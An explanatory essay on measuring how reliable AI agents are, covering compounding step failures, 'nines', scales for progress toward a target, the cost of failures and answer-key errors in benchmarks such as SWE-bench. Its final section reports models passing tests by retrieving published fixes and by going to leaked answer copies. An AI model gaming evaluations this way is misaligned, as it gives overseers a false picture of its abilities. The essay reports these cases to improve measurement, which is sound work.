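# Measuring how close AI systems are to fully reliable performance

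## What it means for an AI system to be partly reliable

A system's reliability is the probability that it does its job correctly under stated conditions when it is used. Engineers have long quantified the reliability of valves, relays and aircraft controls, and people who build or buy AI agents now want similar figures. An agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, chooses a series of actions and carries them out through software tools such as a database or a payment service. Companies often describe an agent's progress as a fraction of a finished product. A company might announce, for example, that its agent "is 90% of the way to handling refunds alone".

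The company could mean that the agent settles 90 of every 100 refund requests correctly without help. It could also mean that the agent can do nine of the ten steps in a refund, such as finding the order, checking the date and reading the policy. Or it could mean that the engineers have finished 90% of the work they planned. An agent that can do nine steps but cannot issue the payment completes no refunds. An agent that attempts all ten steps and gets each one right 90% of the time completes about 35% of refunds, if errors at different steps are unrelated. The engineering figure doesn't imply any success rate, since a team can finish 90% of its planned work before the agent handles a live request.

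### The basic terms

A *component* is a separately testable part of a system, such as a model call, a tool or a step. *End-to-end success* means that the whole task comes out right, from the request to the final result, without human repair. The *success rate* is the probability that one attempt at a task from a stated population succeeds, and the *failure rate* is one minus that. The population matters because success on 90% of refunds for single, undamaged items is a different achievement from success on 90% of all refund requests after Christmas. A *reliability target* is the success rate that a given use requires, such as 99.9%.

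Differences between high success rates look small in percentage points, so engineers often count *nines*, the number of tenfold cuts in the failure rate. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is −log₁₀(failure rate), so 95% is about 1.3 nines. Over 10,000 refund requests, one nine means 1,000 failures, two nines 100 and three nines 10. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the success rate but removes nine of every ten remaining failures. The number of nines doesn't measure effort, so the common claim that each nine takes the same amount of work needs separate evidence.

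### Chains of steps and independence

Two steps are *independent* when the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other. The probability that both succeed is then the product of their separate probabilities. If each succeeds 99% of the time, both succeed 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. Every further step multiplies the result by 0.99 again, so a chain of *n* independent steps, each with success probability *p*, succeeds with probability

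$$p^n$$

provided that every step has to work and nothing later in the chain repairs an earlier mistake. At 99% per step, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time and 70 steps about 49% of the time. To complete 70 steps correctly 99% of the time, each step needs a success rate of about 99.986%, or one failure in roughly 7,000 attempts.

When failures are rare enough, engineers can estimate a chain's failure rate by adding the failure rates of its steps instead of multiplying their success rates. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a guide to safety devices, adds the hourly failure rates along a chain and compares the total with the permitted maximum. If each step fails once in 10,000 times, addition over 70 steps gives a failure rate of 0.70%, close to the exact answer of 0.698%. Addition is much less accurate when each step fails once in 100 times, giving 70% when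 the true rate is about 51%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 1% of customers write in a language the agent handles badly, and that all 70 steps fail on their requests and succeed on all others. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time when tested alone, and so does the whole chain. Now suppose that each step fails on a different 1% of requests, with no overlap. Only 30% of requests then succeed. A success rate of 99% per step is therefore compatible with an end-to-end rate anywhere from 30% to 99%, and assuming independence gives 49%. Aircraft engineers face the same problem when they combine the failure probabilities of separate systems. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration warns manufacturers that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for specific studies of whatever could make several systems fail together.

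### Capability and reliability

An agent has a *capability* if it can do a task at least some of the time, and it is *reliable* if it does the task every time. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, then in ten attempts it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time. One success is enough for a demonstration video, but a refund desk that handles ten such requests a day needs the agent to succeed at all of them.

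Two agents with the same success rate can also be very different to work with. If a firm handles ten equally common kinds of refund, one agent might always get nine kinds right and always get gift cards wrong, while another fails on a random tenth of all refunds. The firm can send gift card refunds to a person and leave the rest to the first agent. With the second, it must check every case or accept the errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate does not distinguish between such agents.

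### What "fully reliable" can mean

Calling a system partly reliable also requires a definition of full reliability. The most literal definition is never failing, which no machine or person achieves. No run of successes, however long, can prove that a system will never fail, and safety engineers do not claim it. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites where a major accident is possible, sets a lower limit on the failure rate anyone may claim. Even for high-integrity systems that work continuously, that limit is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in a billion hours.

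A second definition is the performance of a competent human, which can be a low bar. HSE typically assumes that in a well-designed plant, an operator who has to act on demand will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. The lowest failure rate it accepts is one in a hundred, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These are planning assumptions for plant operators, and a clerk who processes routine refunds may well do better. Anyone who uses the human standard therefore has to measure people on the same tasks as the agent.

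Most engineering fields state how much failure is acceptable, depending on its consequences. The limits below come from aviation and from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The standard grades safety functions on four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with level 4 the strictest.

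| Failure | Tolerated probability | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, major: significant reduction in safety margins | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 5 |
| Aircraft, hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 7 |
| Aircraft, catastrophic: normally loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 9 |
| SIL 3, function needed occasionally | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | 3 to 4 |
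| SIL 4, function needed occasionally | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per demand | 4 to 5 |
| SIL 4, function needed often or continuously | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per hour | 8 to 9 |

The FAA sets the aviation limits, and each applies to one failure condition, a specific way in which things can go wrong, rather than to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion limit comes from dividing a larger allowance, fewer than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure leads to catastrophe, and the FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can in fact happen.

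IEC 61508 has separate target tables for functions that a plant rarely calls on and for those in frequent or continuous use. The ranges above follow the reproduction by Engineers Ireland, a professional body. Some other accounts of level 4 differ. HSE gives 10⁻⁶ as the best claim for occasional use, which lies outside the range, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a requirement of less than 10⁻⁵, which is the range's lower limit, not the threshold for entering level 4. The standard does not specify which level an application needs, as the equipment maker Omron notes, so somebody has to work that out from the harm a failure would do.

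The unit of these tolerances and the kind of failure they count also matter for AI agents. An agent with a success rate of 99.9% per request that handles 20 requests an hour fails about once every 50 hours, so three nines per request amounts to fewer than two nines per hour. SIL figures cover *dangerous* failures. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, distinguishes these from safe failures, which cannot leave the protective system in a hazardous state or unable to act. For a refund agent, paying the wrong customer might count as a dangerous failure, and passing a request to a colleague unnecessarily as a safe one.

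An AI agent is fully reliable for a given use if it fails no more often than the firm has decided to tolerate. An agent that succeeds on 99% of requests is fully reliable for a use that requires 98%, but if the use requires 99.9%, the agent fails ten times as often as allowed.

### Why engineers call AI components probabilistic

Part of the randomness is deliberate. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a procedure known as *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how far the draw favours the highest scores. With scores *y* and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i*, in the form that *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives, is

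$$\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "approve" with a score of 2 and "decline" with a score of 1. The software picks "approve" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. This percentage approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero, and at zero the software picks the token with the higher score.

An AI system's results also vary because its inputs do. Customers word the same request in different ways, attach the wrong receipt or ask for two things at once. Even a program with no randomness has a success rate across these requests, because nobody knows which one will come next.

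Temperature zero should in theory give the same output for the same input, but it often does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding and batch size, whereas many engineers blame chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer returns 0 for (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The token scores for one user's request therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and all the text that follows builds on a different word. When the company ran one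 prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model, it got 80 different outputs. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 were identical.

How much the variation remaining at temperature zero matters depends on the task. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several chips and batch sizes and found negligible effects for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8, so confident choices are mostly unaffected. For the short grammar items in *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, the variation is smaller than the gaps between models that the paper treats as meaningful. Long chains of reasoning are more affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning and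 affect accuracy. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero at all.

Developers can remove this run-to-run variation if they accept slower performance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fully repeatable mode, with an average slowdown of about 34%, for SGLang, a program for running language models. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since a deterministic agent that reads 3 April as 4 March will make the same mistake every time it sees that request.

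Conventional hardware also fails at random. Its parts are subject to wear and tear, and the resulting breakdowns occur "randomly in time", according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. Rausand contrasts these *random hardware failures* with *systematic failures*, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design error. Engineers can eliminate the latter only by changing the design, the procedures or the documentation. Safety integrity covers both types, according to IEC (2022). Even a relay in a certified shutdown system thus succeeds only with some probability, yet engineers build dependable systems out of relays, so randomness alone cannot disqualify an AI component.

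It is harder to know how the component fails. According to HSE, IEC 61508 is more demanding for subsystems whose behaviour is not well defined, such as programmable systems. The FAA uses its probability figures only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of checking the requirements and verifying the design against them. A language model's errors have features of both classes. They look systematic because the model does not wear out, and its faults come from training and are present in every copy. But they also occur with some frequency, because requests vary and the software draws tokens at random. That frequency depends on both the model and the mix of requests, so a success rate measured on last year's refunds can be wrong for this year's even if nobody has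 changed the agent.

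## Choosing the scale on which the fraction is measured

Two people can agree on an agent's success rate and reliability target but disagree about how close the agent is to the target. For example, suppose a refund agent settles 90% of requests correctly, its previous version settled 50%, and the firm's target is 99.9%. Depending on the scale, the agent is 90%, 80%, 33%, 32% or 1% of the way to the target.

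### Five scales for one agent

In the formulas below, *s* is the agent's success rate (0.9), *b* is the earlier version's (0.5) and *t* is the target (0.999). The simplest fraction is the ratio of success rates:

$$\frac{s}{t}=\frac{0.9}{0.999}\approx 90\%$$

The firm wants the agent to settle 999 of every 1,000 requests, and the agent settles 900. The ratio, 900/999, is the share of the desired output that the firm already gets, and it doesn't depend on what happens to the other 100 customers.

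A team that spends its days fixing faults may prefer to count the failures it has got rid of. The earlier version failed on 500 requests in 1,000 and the target allows one, so there were 499 failures too many. The current agent has removed 400 of them:

$$\frac{s-b}{t-b}=\frac{0.4}{0.499}\approx 80\%$$

This share of the excess failures depends on which earlier version the team picks. If the team picks one that succeeded 80% of the time, the same agent is only halfway to the target.

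The fraction in nines compares the tenfold cuts in the failure rate:

$$\frac{-\log_{10}(1-s)}{-\log_{10}(1-t)}=\frac{1}{3}\approx 33\%$$

The target requires three such cuts, and the agent has made the first. One percentage point can be a large or a small difference on this scale. In *Nines of safety*, Terence Tao (2021) gives the example that 98% and 99% differ by 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01.

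The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, here nine to one. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of that number:

$$\frac{\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}}{\log_{10}\frac{t}{1-t}}=\frac{0.954}{3.000}\approx 32\%$$

Zero on the log-odds scale means a 50% success rate, so the fraction shows how far the agent has moved from there towards the target. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an essay that compares safety thresholds across fields, uses log-odds partly because swapping success and failure changes only the sign. Getting from 10% to 50% therefore counts as much as getting from 50% to 90%. Log-odds and nines differ by log₁₀ *s*, so they almost coincide at high success rates but not at low ones. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has 0.15 nines, but in log-odds it is minus 12% of the way to the target.

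The last scale is the average number of tasks per failure:

$$\frac{1/(1-s)}{1/(1-t)}=\frac{10}{1{,}000}=1\%$$

If failures are independent, this is also the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure, as Tao shows. If the firm switches an agent off at its first mistake, the current agent will handle ten requests on average, and an agent that meets the target will handle 1,000.

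Manufacturers sometimes use another scale, the number of *sigmas*. A system has *n* sigmas if it fails as often as a normally distributed variable falls more than *n* standard deviations above its mean. Using the conversion in *Nines and sigmas* (Cook, 2019), the agent has 1.28 of the required 3.09 sigmas, or 41%.

Each of these calculations applies a function to the success rate, sets a zero point, and divides the distance covered by the distance required. Every function here rises with the success rate, so all the scales rank any two agents in the same order. They differ in how much they stretch the last few percentage points before 100%.

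### A target of exactly 100%

The stretching matters most when somebody changes the target. Here is the same agent, still at 90% and up from 50%, against four targets:

| Scale | Target 99% | Target 99.9% | Target 99.9999% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Excess failures removed | 82% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Nines | 50% | 33% | 17% | target infinite |
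| Log-odds | 48% | 32% | 16% | target infinite |
| Tasks per failure | 10% | 1% | 0.001% | target infinite |

A system that never fails has infinitely many nines, infinite log-odds and an infinite run of tasks before its first failure. On these three scales, any agent that sometimes fails is infinitely far from perfect, whether it fails once in a million requests or every other time. The claim that a probabilistic component is no fraction at all of a perfect one is therefore true on these scales but not on the other two, where the agent is 90% or 80% of the way to perfection.

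A fraction in nines therefore needs a finite target, and most uses have one. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its method of running large online services, describes 100% as the wrong target for "basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Users reach an online service through a laptop, a home network and a power grid, which together are available far less than 99.999% of the time, so no user could notice if the service itself went from 99.999% to 100%. Google treats the target as a product decision that depends on what users will put up with and what alternatives they have. Even the exceptions need a finite target in practice, as aircraft do.

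The choice of a finite target changes the answer. Measured in nines, an agent with a 90% success rate is halfway to 99% but only a sixth of the way to 99.9999%. The ratio of its success rate to the target barely changes, staying at about nine-tenths. This apparent robustness is a weakness, because a firm that needs 99.9999% can tolerate only one ten-thousandth of the failures that a firm with a 99% target can.

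### Which fractions are meaningful

Measurement theory is the study of how numbers represent things and what one may do with those numbers. Length can be measured equally well in inches or centimetres, and the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that do not depend on such choices. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement (1996)* describes how he classified scales by how their numbers may be changed. On an *ordinal* scale, such as a ranking, one may replace the numbers with any others in the same order. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius temperature, both the unit and the zero are arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as mass, has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary.

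Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add the *absolute* scale, on which nothing is arbitrary. Their example is the number of people in a room. They also define a *meaningful* statement as one whose truth does not change under any permitted change of scale. If it was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today, the ratio of the temperatures is 1.10, but in Celsius it is 1.15, so the statement that today is 10% hotter is not meaningful. Statements about ratios of temperature differences are meaningful. If the readings on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

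A success rate is one count divided by another, so it cannot be rescaled, and the ratio of two success rates passes the test. The share of excess failures removed also passes, because it is a ratio of differences and would stay the same even on an interval scale. Counting nines requires choosing a logarithm base, but the choice doesn't change the fraction. If we count halvings of the failure rate instead of tenfold cuts, the agent has made 3.3 of the required 10, which is again 33%.

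That holds as long as everybody agrees on what a single attempt is. A refund request is a natural unit, but driving has none. According to The Technium's *The March of Nines*, human drivers cause a collision with an injury about once in a million miles, which is six nines per mile. An automated car that caused one every 10,000 miles would have four nines per mile, or 67% of the human standard. The same car would be at 50% if measured per 100 miles, where it has two nines and the human four, and at 33% per 1,000 miles, where it has one and the human three.

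A stretch of road 100 times longer carries about 100 times the risk, which takes two nines off both the car's record and the human's. Tao gives the general rule that repeating a risk *n* times independently removes about log₁₀ *n* nines, so a daily safety figure loses 2.6 nines when restated per year. Where the unit of exposure is arbitrary, a fraction of nines therefore has the same defect as a ratio of Celsius temperatures, and so does a fraction of log-odds. The difference in nines stays the same. The car is two nines short of the human by any unit in the example, so its accident rate has to fall a hundredfold to match the human's. Miles per accident have a true zero, and the car's figure is 1% of the human's however long the stretch.

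If someone says that an agent is "90% of the way to reliable" without naming a scale, the figure can only be used to rank agents, because their order is all that the possible scales have in common. We can tell that a new version is closer to reliable than the old one, but not by what fraction.

A ratio can pass the test without being useful. The square root of 0.9 divided by the square root of 0.999 is 95%, and this ratio is as stable under rescaling as the ratio of success rates, but no firm has a reason to care about it. Suppes and Zinnes note in a footnote that their definition may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. To judge whether a fraction measures anything useful, one also has to look at what the agent is worth to the people who use it.

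### Whether 90% of the time is 90% of the thing

A spam filter is a good example of a probabilistic component whose value can be measured as a fraction of a perfect one's. If 100 junk messages arrive in a day and the filter catches a random 90, the user deletes ten by hand instead of 100. The filter has done about 90% of the work of a perfect filter, provided it doesn't throw away any genuine mail. Google's *Embracing Risk* applies the same reasoning to revenue. For a service that earns $1 million from requests of equal value, raising the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09% of $1 million, or $900, so the improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than that. By the same reasoning, a service that answers 90% of its requests earns 90% of what a perfect one would.

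The standard counterexample is a brake that works on nine presses of the pedal out of ten, which nobody would call 90% of a brake. But the phrase could also describe a brake that always delivers 90% of the normal stopping force. That is most of a brake, since the car needs only about 11% more distance to stop. A single percentage can therefore mean that something is partly effective every time or fully effective some of the time, which are very different properties.

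In *Are better models better?*, the analyst Benedict Evans argues against using the fraction for office work. Early in 2025 he asked a ChatGPT model how many elevator operators the 1980 US census had counted. The model gave him wrong figures, even after he gave it the right document and told it where to look. Models have improved a great deal since, but his argument is about how they are used. He could not tell whether an answer was right without doing the whole job himself, so an answer that was only more likely to be right was no use to him. For such tasks, he writes, quality is "not a percentage, but a binary". He exempts work in which mistakes are easy to see and fix, such as a draft email.

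The fact that each answer is either right or wrong doesn't rule out a fraction, because the spam filter also gets each message either right or wrong. Evans also allows that models might converge on being right 99.99% of the time, in which case it might not matter whether they understand anything. Evans thereby accepts a finite target and states it as a percentage.

The filter and the brake differ in how much worse off a failure leaves someone than not having the component at all. A user whose filter misses a message has to delete it, as he would have done without a filter. A driver whose brake fails at a junction is much worse off than if he had left the car at home. The elevator figure falls between the two, since a wrong number does little harm in a draft and a lot in a published report.

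### Putting a price on failure

A short formula covers all of these cases. Let a success be worth 1 and let a failure cost *c*, both in comparison with leaving the component switched off, which is worth 0. The average value per task is then

$$V(s)=s-(1-s)\,c$$

If a failure costs nothing, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 0.9 per task, or 90% as much as a perfect one. Now suppose each correct refund saves the firm $5 of a clerk's time and each wrong one costs $100 to put right, so *c* is 20. Over 1,000 requests, the same agent saves $4,500 but causes $10,000 of damage, so the firm loses $5,500, which is −1.1 per request in units of $5. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would save the firm a net $4,895.

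Setting the value to zero gives the break-even success rate:

$$s^{*}=\frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Cost of a failure (*c*) | Break-even rate | Value at 90% | Value at 99% | Value at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −1.10 | 0.79 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −9.10 | −0.01 | 0.899 |
| 999 | 99.9% | −99.0 | −9.0 | 0 |

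When a failure costs 20, going from one nine to two turns a loss into most of the available profit, and a third nine adds little. When a failure costs 100, an agent with two nines still makes a small loss and becomes profitable only with a third. The number of nines therefore doesn't measure an agent's value, which also depends on the cost of failure.

Dividing by the value of a perfect component, which is 1, and writing the formula in terms of the break-even rate gives

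$$\frac{V(s)}{V(1)}=\frac{s-s^{*}}{1-s^{*}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives the same expression for the reward of a language model that may either answer a question or decline it. The expression has the form of the ratio of success rates, but its zero is at the break-even point. For the spam filter, the break-even point is 0%, so a success rate of 90% still scores 90%. For a brake, it is so close to 100% that a success rate of 90% scores far below zero. The two positions are both correct, for different values of *c*.

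With a finite target, *t* replaces 1 in the denominator. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the break-even rate is 50% and the fraction is 0.4/0.499, or 80%. In this example, that happens to equal the share of excess failures removed since the earlier version. Suppes and Zinnes list utility, a numerical measure of how much someone values an outcome, among the interval scales, which have no zero of their own. Anyone who states a fraction of value therefore has to choose a zero by saying what would happen otherwise.

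The formula measures the agent's value relative to leaving it off. If the firm already runs the earlier version and would otherwise keep running it, that version becomes the baseline. With $5 gained per success and $100 lost per failure, the earlier version loses $47,500 per 1,000 requests. The current agent improves on that by $42,000, which is 80% of the $52,395 improvement that an agent at the target would bring. The result is 80% for any value of *c* because the agent's value rises linearly with its success rate. A manager can therefore truthfully report that the project has delivered 80% of the planned improvement, even though the firm would save $5,500 per 1,000 requests by switching the agent off.

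Solving the break-even equation for *c* gives *c* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Anyone who requires a success rate of at least *p* before using a component is therefore treating one failure as bad enough to cancel the benefit of *c* successes, which is 9 for 90%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. This number grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%, so refusing to use a component unless it is perfect means treating a single failure as infinitely bad.

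Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of AI tests. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the test demands. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, though their formula gives 3.) They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. This sets the penalty *c* to zero, so a published accuracy score is a fair estimate of value only where a wrong answer does no more harm than declining. They also explain that test designers can't look up the correct penalty, because the harm of an error depends on the problem, the application and the users.

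Models can partly learn to respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions whose prompts included the required accuracy. As that figure rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Both changes are in the right direction, but 81% is still below the required 90%. With the corresponding penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, answers of that accuracy score about minus 0.9 on average, so the model would have scored better by declining every question.

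### When one price is not enough

The formula uses a single cost, *c*, for every failure, but real failures range from a clumsy sentence to a payment to the wrong account. The average cost is enough to calculate the expected value, but rare disasters can dominate that average. If 99 failures in 100 cost 0.1 each and the hundredth costs 2,000, the average is about 20. A team that examined 50 failures would have a 61% chance of seeing no expensive ones, in which case it would conclude that *c* was 0.1 and the agent profitable.

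Rabanser and colleagues deal with this by keeping harm out of their overall reliability score. They calculate a safety score, which multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, but they treat any deterioration in it as a separate hard constraint because an average would obscure the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their severity weights support this decision, since a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one (1 versus 0.25). No average built on those weights could represent a ratio of 20,000 to one.

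Some failures also stop the service, so its total value is no longer the sum of the values of individual tasks. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the problem while the service runs. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair. When every failure stops the service, its value depends on how much work gets done before the first one. The right scale is then the average number of tasks per failure. On that scale, an agent with a 90% success rate is 1% of the way to 99.9%.

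## Defining success and repeating the same task

The calculations so far took the refund agent's success rate as given. To measure it, the firm first has to state which tasks the rate covers, define success, and check the answer key, the list of correct results it uses to grade the agent. It also needs to know how often people succeed on the same tasks. It should then run the agent several times on each task.

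### The tasks and the definition of success

In classical reliability engineering, a success rate requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system and a range of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are ill-defined for AI agents in general, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A firm that wants an agent for one job has less of this problem, because it can draw its test tasks at random from, for example, last quarter's refund requests, including the misspelt, duplicated and fraudulent ones.

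The mix of tasks can change the result a great deal. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent agents on 97 analyses of industrial data. Before some of the analyses, the agent has to check a precondition, such as whether a measuring gauge is accurate enough, and stop or change course if the check fails. The agents chose correctly in 92% of the decisions where they should have carried on, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course. Their overall rate would be about 85% if one decision in ten required stopping or changing course, and about 55% if half did. A refund test that contains no requests the agent should refuse would overstate its reliability in the same way.

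A grader can judge an agent by its final result or by how it got there. Tau-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, compares the final state of the customer database with the correct one. An agent that changes the right booking without verifying the caller's identity would therefore pass. In DMAIC-Bench, the choice of criterion affects the score more than the choice of agent. On a sample of decisions that called for a halt, the automatic grader, which counts any forbidden calculation as an error, put the agents' accuracy at 17%. Experts who judged the written reports put it at 50%, partly because some agents ran the calculation but then withheld its result. By comparison, the best and worst of the 13 agents were 15 points apart under the automatic grader.

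The instructions also have to state what the grader will check. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, to state the success criteria. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 61% to 67%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from vague instructions. If a firm's customers give equally vague instructions, the firm should keep its test instructions vague and count misunderstandings as failures.

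### Errors in the answer key

Suppose the grader rejects a fraction α of correct results and accepts a fraction β of wrong ones. An agent with a true success rate *s* then gets a measured rate of

$$m = s(1-\alpha) + (1-s)\beta$$

If the grader never accepts wrong work but rejects correct work at rate α, a perfect agent scores 1 − α rather than 1. The table shows how this lower ceiling brings the scores of good agents closer together.

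| True success rate | Measured, α = 0.1% | α = 2% | α = 16% | α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.9% | 88.2% | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 83.2% | 69.3% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

With α at 2%, the measured success rates of an agent with two nines and one with three differ by less than a percentage point, and two-thirds of the failures recorded for the first agent are the grader's mistakes. A test can show at most −log₁₀ α nines, which is 1.7 here. To demonstrate three nines, the firm needs a grader that wrongly rejects well under one correct result in a thousand.

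Such errors are called *label noise*, and popular benchmarks have far more of it than 2%. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025), cited by Rabanser and colleagues, found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous specifications. If all 24 caused the grader to reject correct work, a perfect agent would score 52%. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, measured accuracy rose for every agent. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Their consistency from run to run did not reliably improve, perhaps because a grader with a wrong answer key can reject the same correct answer every time.

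Expert review reduces label noise but may leave a lot of it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, and an agent passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 to fix faults in the original SWE-bench. Some of the original tests were so specific that they could reject correct repairs, many tasks could be read in several ways but the tests accepted only one, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Three experts vetted each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, according to OpenAI, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so the ceiling is about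 84% even if the other 418 problems are sound.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the new test, which found about 30% of its tasks broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The highest achievable score is therefore between about 70% and 85%, depending on whose judgement one accepts.

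Frontier models nevertheless went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, at least ten points of the final score came from broken tasks. An agent can pass a broken task by luck or memory. For example, some tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose, which an agent may guess or recall from the published code. Near the ceiling, a rising score can therefore mean that agents have become better at reproducing the published solution.

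OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems a model often failed. Such an audit finds correct work the grader rejected but is bound to miss most of the wrong work the grader accepted. Fixing only the first kind of error raises every agent's score. A firm that audits its own answer key should sample items at random, including those the agent passed. Peng and colleagues came closer to this when they asked certified experts to judge 60 decisions blind. The experts agreed with the key on 39 of 40 decisions to halt but on only 16 of 20 decisions to continue.

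### How to score cheating

An agent can also pass a sound test without doing the work. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, analyzed how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had dropped the test after catching models copying fixes in this way.

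Test set-ups sometimes give agents access to the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard accompanying the work of Rabanser and colleagues, lists three leaks in their own set-up for GAIA, a test of general assistance with web pages and files. One input file contained the correct answer, some folder names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many runs, the agent went straight to one of these copies. The researchers closed all three leaks before producing their final results.

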